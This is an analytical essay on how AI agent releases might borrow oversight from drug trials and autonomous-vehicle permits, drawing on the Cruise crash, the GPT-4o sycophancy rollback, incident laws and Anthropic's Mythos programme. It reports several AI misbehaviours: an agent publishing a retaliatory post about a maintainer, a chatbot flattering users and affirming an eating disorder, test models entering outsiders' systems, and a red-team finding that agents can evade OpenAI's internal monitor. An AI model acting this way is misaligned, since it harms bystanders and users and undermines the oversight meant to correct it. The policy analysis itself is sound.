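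People who install a preview agent are much better off than the forum members in one respect, since they know they are using AI and can refuse. But they may also have more to lose, because they could lose files or money, whereas the forum members risked being deceived by a machine. The legal definition of research depends on the investigator's purpose, not on the danger to the people involved. Under the Common Rule, a federally funded persuasion study may need an ethics committee's approval, while a company needs no such approval to give a million people an agent that reads and sends their email. A better rule for agents would depend on what the agent can do to people and how well its failures have been measured.

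The Zurich study also shows that review is worth little if researchers can ignore the result. An AI company's internal ethics board would have the same weakness if it could only advise the team that wants to launch.

### What people understand when they agree

Many participants in drug trials misunderstand what they have agreed to, even though trial staff are supposed to explain it in person and answer questions. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam et al., 2015) combined the results of 103 studies. About 76% of participants understood that they could leave at any time, but only about 55% could name at least one risk, and 52% understood randomisation, in which chance decides who gets which treatment.

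Online contracts do far worse, because hardly anyone opens them. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers looked at the licence agreement. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2018) asked 543 students to join an invented social network, and 98% missed clauses that included a promise to hand over their first-born child as payment.

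The figures aren't directly comparable, because the trial studies measured understanding and the software study measured whether people opened a document. People might also read more carefully before giving an agent access to their bank account than before joining a social network. But so few people read the terms of service that adding a paragraph about prompt injection would inform almost nobody.

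A company could explain the risk when a customer grants a permission. Before connecting an email account, for example, the customer might see a short notice with the agent's latest attack success rate, a list of irreversible actions, and the most the company will pay if something goes wrong. The company could then ask one question, such as whether the agent can permanently delete messages, and block the connection until the customer answers correctly. It could test different wordings on thousands of people, which few drug trials can do. Some customers would give up at this step and the company would lose sales, but those who continued would be more likely to know what they were accepting.

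This kind of consent would let cautious people stay out and help others decide which accounts to connect. It would also make it harder for a company to advertise an agent as dependable while warning against relying on it in the small print. But if 11.2% of attacks succeed, the same proportion will succeed against a customer who has read and understood the figure. Customers also cannot judge a risk that the company has not measured, as is common early in a release.

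Customers also can't consent for other people, such as a colleague whose files an agent can open. Researchers face a similar problem when they test emergency treatments on unconscious patients. American rules allow such studies only when the situation is life-threatening and the patients themselves stand to benefit. Researchers must consult the communities where the study will take place, publish the plans and risks beforehand and the results afterwards, and set up an independent data monitoring committee. They must also tell the patient or family as soon as they can, and let them withdraw.

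Most agents could not meet the requirement that the people exposed to them stand to benefit, since the colleague may gain nothing. But the other protections would be fairly easy to adapt. A company could publish its plans before launching a preview and report the harms to outsiders afterwards, and a data monitoring committee for agents could review those harms along with harms to users. The case for this kind of outside scrutiny is stronger when a company can rely less on consent.

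## Self-driving cars in California: staged permits and people who never agreed

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads expose pedestrians and other drivers to risk, and cannot ask them all for consent. To protect them, California requires companies to obtain permits in stages, carry insurance and report what goes wrong. The state can also order a company's cars off the road. It did this in October 2023 to Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), after one of its cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street.

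### Three permits

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to run a commercial service. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* contains the detailed conditions for testing, and its *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* contains those for deployment.

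| Permit | Evidence the company needs first | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Tests in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads | Trained driver at the wheel; proof that the company can pay $5 million in damages; no fares |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver (500,000 for heavy trucks) | Staff monitor the cars remotely; written notice to local authorities; no fares |
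| Deployment | 50,000 miles without a driver (500,000 for heavy trucks) | The DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk"; regular reports on mileage, collisions and stranded cars |

The ban on fares resembles the limits on charging for investigational drugs, but is simpler and stricter. With each application, the company must also describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the safety case. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), and the 2026 rules did not change the CPUC's requirements.

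Each permit covers particular places, types of road, speeds and hours. A company with a deployment permit must drive another 25,000 test miles, update its safety case and wait for approval before it can enter a new area or raise its cars' top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. This is close to the European rule that researchers must review each group's results before giving the next group a higher dose.

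California's rules do not require approval for a new version of the driving software, although an update could change how every car behaves on the same streets. A similar rule for AI agents would need to cover updates to the underlying model.

### The collision and what Cruise disclosed

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the accident as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her.

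Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what happened next. The programmer Dan Luu has published notes on the firm's report. At 3:45 a.m. a Cruise employee told colleagues that the car had moved again after stopping. More than 100 staff knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that morning. Early that afternoon, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet, and the chief executive and chief operating officer said no.

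The DMV and Cruise disagree about what officials saw. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that Cruise showed the department on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full recording on 13 October. But according to the findings that Cruise released from Quinn Emanuel's report, staff played, or tried to play, the full video, and a poor internet connection probably disrupted it in three meetings. The firm interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators.

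Both accounts agree that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to the DMV. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had expected the officials to watch the video and ask questions. Later that day, San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials watched the video without technical trouble and did ask about the second movement.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, within a day and again after ten days. Both written reports left out the dragging, although Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on the first day. A bad connection doesn't explain these omissions as easily. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that staff meant to mislead regulators. But in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department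 of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

### The suspension, the recall and the end of the company

On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It concluded that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) states that the suspension had no fixed end, which is also true of an FDA clinical hold. CBS News reported that Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the DMV had in effect sent the company back to the first step.

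Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide. In November it recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems and wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the required 50,000 miles of driverless testing would have had at most a 0.5% chance of revealing it. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Cruise had driven more than 5 million miles before this accident, its first to injure a pedestrian. The estimate is Cruise's own, but even if the true rate is ten times higher, the required testing would probably not have revealed the fault.

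Cruise might have found the fault more safely by staging the accident with a dummy on the ground in front of the car. But testers can only stage events they have thought of, and the same limit applies to the staged prompt injections used to test agents.

The penalties were small for a company of Cruise's size. It paid a criminal fine of $500,000 under an agreement that suspended the prosecution for three years, and the CPUC fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The chief executive and many other senior staff left. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. GM did not mention the collision, so nobody can say how much the suspension contributed to the decision. Cruise's main rival, Waymo, could keep operating because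 the DMV's order applied only to Cruise, as KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported.

### What made the suspension possible

The DMV could stop Cruise quickly, without suing the company or proving a crime, because Cruise needed the department's permits to operate. A company that offers a preview agent usually has no comparable permit to lose, although governments can sometimes use other laws, as a later section describes.

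Reporting duties also mattered, even though Cruise handled them badly. Because Cruise had a duty to be truthful, its failure to mention the dragging became a reason for the suspension and later the basis of a criminal charge. An AI company that chose not to mention that its agent had deleted customers' files might not be breaking any reporting rule.

The DMV also needed evidence that did not depend on Cruise's goodwill. The collision happened on a busy street, and firefighters freed the woman from under the car. Several public bodies were investigating the accident, and one of them told the DMV what Cruise had not. Fewer people see an AI agent's mistakes. If an agent sends a damaging email, perhaps only the recipient will see it, and the recipient may not know that an agent wrote it.

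Even with these advantages, the DMV took 22 days to act, and it had the full video for the last 11. Cruise's cars kept driving with the faulty software throughout. Cruise later estimated that a repeat in that time was unlikely, but its executives did not have that estimate when they refused to ground the fleet on 3 October. They made much the same choice as the staff in Rennes who gave the next dose before they understood why a volunteer was ill.

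The 2026 rules give the DMV more power. It can demand video, the software version and a list of similar incidents, and can suspend a permit if the company fails to respond. It can also impose milder restrictions, such as a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a driver in the car, so it may be more willing to act before it is certain. The rules on keeping evidence still have a gap. Cars must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the Cruise car dragged the woman after the collision.

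### Harm to people outside the test

Several of California's rules protect bystanders without requiring their consent. The $5 million in insurance pays for injuries to strangers as well as passengers. Emergency workers must be able to reach a company's remote staff within 30 seconds. When local emergency officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Since July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice, which the company must pass on to the DMV.

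Local people have less say over whether the cars come. Before testing without a driver, a company must tell local authorities which roads it will use, when, and with how many cars, but it does not need their agreement. San Francisco had asked the CPUC to make the cars meet safety requirements before letting the companies expand there, according to the city's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The commission allowed the expansion in August 2023, less than two months before the collision.

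AI agents expose strangers to risk too. Their errors can affect people who receive their messages, owners of the websites they use, and programmers who must check the code they submit. These people never accepted the company's terms of service, so the liability caps in those terms generally should not bind them. But a stranger who wants compensation must first find out who was responsible. Bystanders can be at risk even before release. In 2026, AI models under test entered real outside systems whose owners had no part in the tests.

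Scott Shambaugh's experience in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to find the person responsible. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, free charting software downloaded about 130 million times a month. AI agents had been sending the project many poor contributions, so its maintainers had decided that every code submission must involve a person who could show that they understood it, as Shambaugh explained in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026).

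An agent called MJ Rathbun, running on the open-source software OpenClaw, proposed a minor speed improvement. Willison wrote that the proposal was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then searched Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and hypocrisy. It later posted an apology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*.

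The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later. In The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator calls the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself, and denies ordering the post or reading it before publication. Nobody has confirmed this account. According to Slashdot, Shambaugh thought there was a 5% chance that a person had been posing as the agent, but argued that the exact degree of autonomy made little difference to potential targets.

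As a precaution, the operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This kept the operator's personal data from leaking but did not protect strangers. The operator also switched between AI models from several companies, so, as Shambaugh pointed out, no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

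An insulting blog post is much less serious than the injuries in San Francisco, and one case cannot show how often agents publish such posts. But officials knew within hours which company ran the car that hit the woman, whereas Shambaugh had nobody to complain to, and no regulator could order the operator to switch the agent off. The code-sharing site GitHub could presumably have closed the agent's account, but the post was already public and the agent could have carried on elsewhere.

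### How medicine protects people who cannot agree

Doctors sometimes need to test emergency treatments on patients who are unconscious and whose relatives cannot arrive in time. The FDA's rule for these studies, 21 CFR 50.24, requires the community consultation, public disclosure and independent monitoring described earlier. A doctor who is not involved in the study must also agree with the ethics committee's approval. The existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers must have no reasonable way to identify patients in advance and ask for their consent.

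The FDA must also authorise the study in writing, whereas an ordinary drug trial can begin if the agency does not object within 30 days. Researchers who can reach relatives in time must give them a chance to refuse.

The community cannot veto the study, but consultation lets the ethics committee hear objections and change it, and publicity lets people opt out. In a trial of the blood substitute PolyHeme that began in 2003, people who did not want the product could wear a blue bracelet to tell ambulance crews. Few people are likely to wear a bracelet in case they have a car crash, so a missing bracelet is weak evidence of what a patient would have wanted.

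A patient can consent to a transplant from an animal, but people nearby may also be at risk. A pig organ could carry a virus that adapts to humans and spreads. A 2001 US Public Health Service guideline therefore asks recipients to accept lifelong monitoring, warn close contacts such as sexual partners, and report any serious unexplained illness among those contacts. It also says the contacts should not donate blood.

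Lifelong monitoring conflicts with the usual right to leave a study at any time. A recipient who stopped attending check-ups would put other people at risk, but doctors could do little to make them return. A similar conflict could arise if a customer deleted an agent's account and history while a stranger was still trying to find out what the agent did.

### Who could speak for an agent's bystanders

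Many uses of agents would not meet the FDA's condition that researchers cannot identify the people at risk in advance, because the user often knows who the bystanders are. Someone who connects an agent to a shared folder can see who else uses it and could tell them first, as a transplant recipient tells close contacts. The software could send the notice automatically. An employer could consult its staff before giving agents access to their files.

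Consulting bystanders is much harder when no one knows in advance who they will be. A hospital knows roughly where its patients live, and a robotaxi company can list the roads its cars will use. But an AI agent that contributes to open-source software might deal with maintainers in a dozen countries in one day, and no public meeting could represent them all.

But people who don't live in the same city may still share a project or a forum, and these groups often already have rules. Matplotlib's maintainers had decided how to handle AI contributions before MJ Rathbun arrived. The Reddit forum in the Zurich study had banned undisclosed AI comments. Both groups had a way to express their wishes, but the people running the AI could ignore them.

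One remedy would be for websites to publish their rules on agents in a standard form that software can read, and for companies to make their agents follow them. This would work somewhat like the PolyHeme bracelet, except that a website would have to set it up only once to cover every visit. Bystanders, many of them volunteers, would still have to do the work of opting out. Some large websites might use the rules to block agents that help customers compare prices. Anyone running an open-source agent could also remove the code that makes it follow the rules.

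Public disclosure and independent monitoring do not depend on geography, so they should be easier to adapt. But outsiders can complain to a monitoring committee only if they know that they have dealt with an agent and where to report it. A company could attach an identifier to everything its agent sends or publishes. Like a number plate, the identifier would let a stranger report the agent without learning the customer's name, and let the company trace the account and stop the agent.

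A good argument against requiring permission for every message is that people also send rude messages and bad code without consulting a community first, and the courts can deal with the worst cases afterwards. But this assumes that the victim can find the sender, and that sending messages takes enough effort to limit how many one person can send. An operator can run many agents with little effort, and they can produce more code than a volunteer has time to review.

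Compulsory insurance, as in California, could pay for rare serious harm, such as when an agent wipes a stranger's database. It would do little for the volunteers, because an hour wasted on a bad contribution is too small a loss to claim for. A daily cap on unsolicited contributions from each operator's agents would help them more, and a site like GitHub could enforce it without knowing where anyone lives.

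## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: monitoring and withdrawal without a set trigger

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users excessively. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. No regulator ordered the withdrawal, and OpenAI had not decided in advance what result would lead to one. Although this was a finished chatbot rather than a preview agent, the case is relevant to agents because companies also update the models inside them, and OpenAI has explained this mistake in unusual detail.

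### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first explanation, says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. To update the model, engineers first train it on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses and the engineers score them using several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

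The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. The new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI also tested the combined model, with mostly good results. It did well in automated tests of maths, coding and conversation. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares them with the rest, people seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that people using this version, known internally as HH, were also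 more likely to come back every day.

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's guidelines for its models already discouraged it, and its rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

Experienced staff also try each model by hand, and some felt that this one was slightly off. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the fault before launch, and a better test would only have confirmed their view. Either way, OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to its testers' doubts, and it has since called the launch "the wrong call".

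Heart specialists once relied on a similarly misleading measure. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of a higher risk of death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) compared two of these drugs with placebos in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but caused more deaths. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Thumbs-up ratings can mislead in the same way, because a person can like an answer that is bad for them.

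### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and published little about it, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another pretended to have an eating disorder, and ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article that cites Bloomberg.

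Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. By comparison, Merrell's recall of thalidomide took almost eight months, and California took 22 days to suspend Cruise.

OpenAI noticed the problem quickly, partly because the flattery was obvious in ordinary conversations and funny enough to share. A fault that appeared only in long, private conversations with distressed people would probably have taken much longer to find. There were already signs of such a fault in March, when Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations,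 and did not yet search conversations for psychological distress.

The rollback may also have removed only part of the problem. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a late-March version, and report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. But Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which would include GG. If GG had a milder form of the same fault, the rollback was more like lowering a drug's dose than stopping the drug.

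The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some might have become ill anyway, and the reporting covers a much longer period than the few days the update was in use, so nobody can say how many of the crises it caused, if any.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. Some new versions would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. The company would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

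In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could still miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI also began searching conversations for signs of self-harm and encouraging people to take breaks during long sessions.

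There is less evidence about how OpenAI now decides whether to launch. Its promise about testers' judgement would matter most when the numbers look good but the testers are worried, and outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has held back an update in such a case. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year, a measure very similar to one on which HH had done well.

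Willison (2025) compared the longer account to a good "outage postmortem", the report engineers write after a service fails. Such reports are useful, but OpenAI chose what to put in this one. OpenAI did not estimate how many people the update had harmed or mention that the restored version might be sycophantic too.

### What a drug sponsor would have had to watch for

In a drug trial, researchers record every adverse event, including a manic episode that nobody suspects the drug caused. OpenAI had the conversations in which such episodes might appear, but was not checking them for this kind of harm. It also had not set a limit that would force it to withdraw the update, as a stopping rule can force researchers to end a trial.

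The FDA's 15-day and 7-day reporting deadlines apply only to serious harms that are "unexpected", meaning that the sponsor's summary of known risks doesn't list the harm, or lists only a milder form. The sponsor also needs evidence that the drug caused the harm, and how much depends on the type of harm. A single case of severe liver injury can be enough, because such injuries are rare and drugs are a well-known cause. For a harm that is also common among people who never took the drug, the sponsor usually has to compare groups and report the harm if it is more frequent among those on the drug.

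Mania and suicidal thoughts are common enough among people who never use a chatbot that one case reveals little about the cause. OpenAI could compare groups far more easily than a drug company can. After releasing GPT-5, it estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that rate, *p*₁, is normal and an update raises it to *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% threshold, the company would need about this many people in each group:

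*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Each group would need about 34,000 people if the update doubled the rate to 0.14%, and about 620,000 if it raised the rate by a fifth. A group of 620,000 is far too large for a drug trial, but it is only about one in 800 of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025.

A company could therefore set a trigger before launch, such as a rise in the rate of flagged conversations, that would automatically restore the old version. But signs in a conversation cannot establish a diagnosis, and the software that detects them will make mistakes. Some harms may also take weeks to develop, while OpenAI released HH to everyone in two days. The comparison would itself be an experiment, so people should at least be able to refuse to take part.

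### Reports after approval

After the FDA approves a drug, nobody follows every patient. Doctors and patients can report suspected harms to the agency, but they do not have to. A company that learns of a serious and unexpected case must report it to the agency within 15 days.

Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. At that rate, 60 reports would represent about 1,000 cases. But the rate varies between drugs and can change when a drug is in the news, so the FDA can't multiply the reports by 17 to find the true number. It also may not know how many people took the drug.

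The system is still useful because it collects reports from people who don't know each other. A doctor may dismiss one odd case, but the FDA can notice that twenty doctors have seen the same thing. People who worried about ChatGPT posted complaints online or wrote to Altman, and the Times had to gather the mental health cases itself.

### The AI incident laws

By late 2026 some AI companies had to report certain incidents by law, but none of the duties below applied when OpenAI released HH. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU AI Act, Article 73 sets reporting duties for high-risk systems, and Article 55 sets them for the most powerful general-purpose models.

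| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; death or injury from loss of control; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
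| New York, RAISE Act | The same four kinds of incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU, Article 73 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | National authority, or the EU's AI Office if one company made both model and system | High-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
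| EU, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | AI Office | In force |

Under both state laws, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Neither state law would have covered the GPT-4o update. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model helping to create a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Even if the model's flattery had caused psychosis in a hundred people, that would not seem to meet any of these conditions. The laws also cover only models trained with more than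 10²⁶ computing operations, and OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4o.

The public would learn little from a state report. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish only an anonymised summary each year. Companies may be able to redact trade secrets even from the copies sent to legislators, according to CalMatters (2025). The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what the reports will lead to. The New York law (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) limits disclosure in similar ways, although Wiley notes that the new office can write further reporting rules.

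The European definition of a serious incident fits this kind of harm better. According to the compliance website Agent Liability EU, it includes serious harm to health that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly", so a user's stay in a psychiatric hospital could count. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report such incidents as an early warning system. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot usually isn't one. The rules that classify systems as high-risk also do not yet apply, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so companies probably have almost nothing to report under Article 73.

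Article 55 comes closest to covering the update. GPT-4o was probably powerful enough to fall under it, and its reporting duty does not depend on whether a chatbot is classed as high-risk. But OpenAI would have had to report only once it knew of a serious injury and had reason to link it to the model. A company that doesn't look for psychological harm may never learn enough to have to report it.

The withdrawal itself might be a better trigger. American makers of medical devices must tell the FDA within 10 working days when they repair or remove a device to reduce a risk to health. If they decide a removal doesn't need reporting, they must keep a record of why. A similar rule for AI could require a company to report which version it withdrew, how many people had used it and what was wrong. It would have applied to the GPT-4o update even without proof that anyone had been hurt.

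Companies might respond to such a rule by withdrawing faulty versions more slowly or by describing withdrawals as routine updates. Regulators could reduce delays by keeping the report short and not penalizing the withdrawal itself. Mislabeled withdrawals would be harder to prevent because AI companies replace models all the time, but inspectors could compare the records with the dates when versions changed.

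### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI brought outside evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

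In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Close access can reveal faults that outsiders would miss. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week test by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent to evade the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

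These evaluators resemble a data monitoring committee in that they see information the public can't and can advise the company but not order it to stop. They have the advantage of being able to publish, whereas a committee normally keeps a trial's results secret until the end. But a committee receives figures on harm on a schedule set in the trial plan, and it often has written thresholds for recommending a stop. Neither announcement created such a routine for customer releases. Anthropic likened METR's staff to examiners who work inside a bank, but bank examiners represent a government agency that can give the bank orders.

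Embedded evaluators might have caught the problem with the GPT-4o update, depending on their assignment and access. An evaluator studying internal agents might never have looked at customers' conversations. But one with an employee's access could have read the Slack discussion about HH and asked why the company was launching it anyway. A published report might still have come too late, because OpenAI began removing the update within days. To act as a monitoring committee, the evaluators would need to see a fixed set of figures on harm before each wider release, and the company would have to answer their advice in writing before going ahead.

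### What a company can and can't take back

OpenAI could replace the April update for everyone because it ran the model on its own servers and had kept the previous version. But rolling back a model doesn't change what people came to believe while using it, or reverse decisions they made as a result, such as leaving a job because ChatGPT praised a bad business plan.

Some users also object when a company withdraws a model. Protests had already led OpenAI to keep GPT-4o once. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that people protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. OpenAI said 0.1% of users still used GPT-4o every day, which would be about 800,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025.

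When a drug causes dependence, doctors often lower the dose gradually. An AI company could likewise give notice and move its most attached users to a new model more slowly. But their attachment is weak evidence that the old model is good for them, since users in the A/B test had preferred HH too. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to ChatGPT more.

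A company can no longer roll back a model if someone else has a copy of its weights, the numbers needed to run it. A thief could keep using a faulty version long after the company had replaced it. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, companies must report the theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, so a regulator may learn of it too late to contain the copies. Requiring companies to report the theft itself would be more useful.

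When a company publishes a model's weights, it also gives up the logs and the comparisons between versions that could reveal a fault. It could keep both for a while by running the model only on its own servers at first, and publishing the weights after measuring the harms it was worried about. Some harms would still appear only after people had changed the model or connected it to new tools, and by then the company could warn users but not make them stop using it.

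## Claude Mythos and Fable: vetted access and a withdrawal ordered by government

OpenAI decided for itself when to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, but in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline within hours. Anthropic already considered one of them, Claude Mythos, too dangerous for general sale and supplied it only to organisations it had vetted. Medicine has written rules for deciding who may have a product that is too risky for general sale, and for ordering a company to stop supplying one.

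### From about 50 organisations to about 200

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack. Because criminals could use it to break into systems, Anthropic gave it to defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their code. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began with 12 American technology and financial firms whose systems control critical infrastructure. About 40 more American software companies joined after Anthropic consulted US security agencies.

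Foreign governments and businesses then also wanted access. The Trump administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas. The company later told officials it had added about 50 others. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* puts the expansion at about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

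A patient who joins a drug trial takes on most of the extra risk, whereas an organisation that joins this programme adds to the risk for everyone whose software Mythos could attack. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each organisation has a 1% chance per year of misusing the model or letting an outsider in, and that these failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure in a year among *n* organisations is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 41% for 52 organisations and 87% for 200. Careful vetting of each newcomer therefore doesn't settle how large the programme should be. The Washington Post, as cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the growing list of organisations damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before the company's next release, on 9 June.

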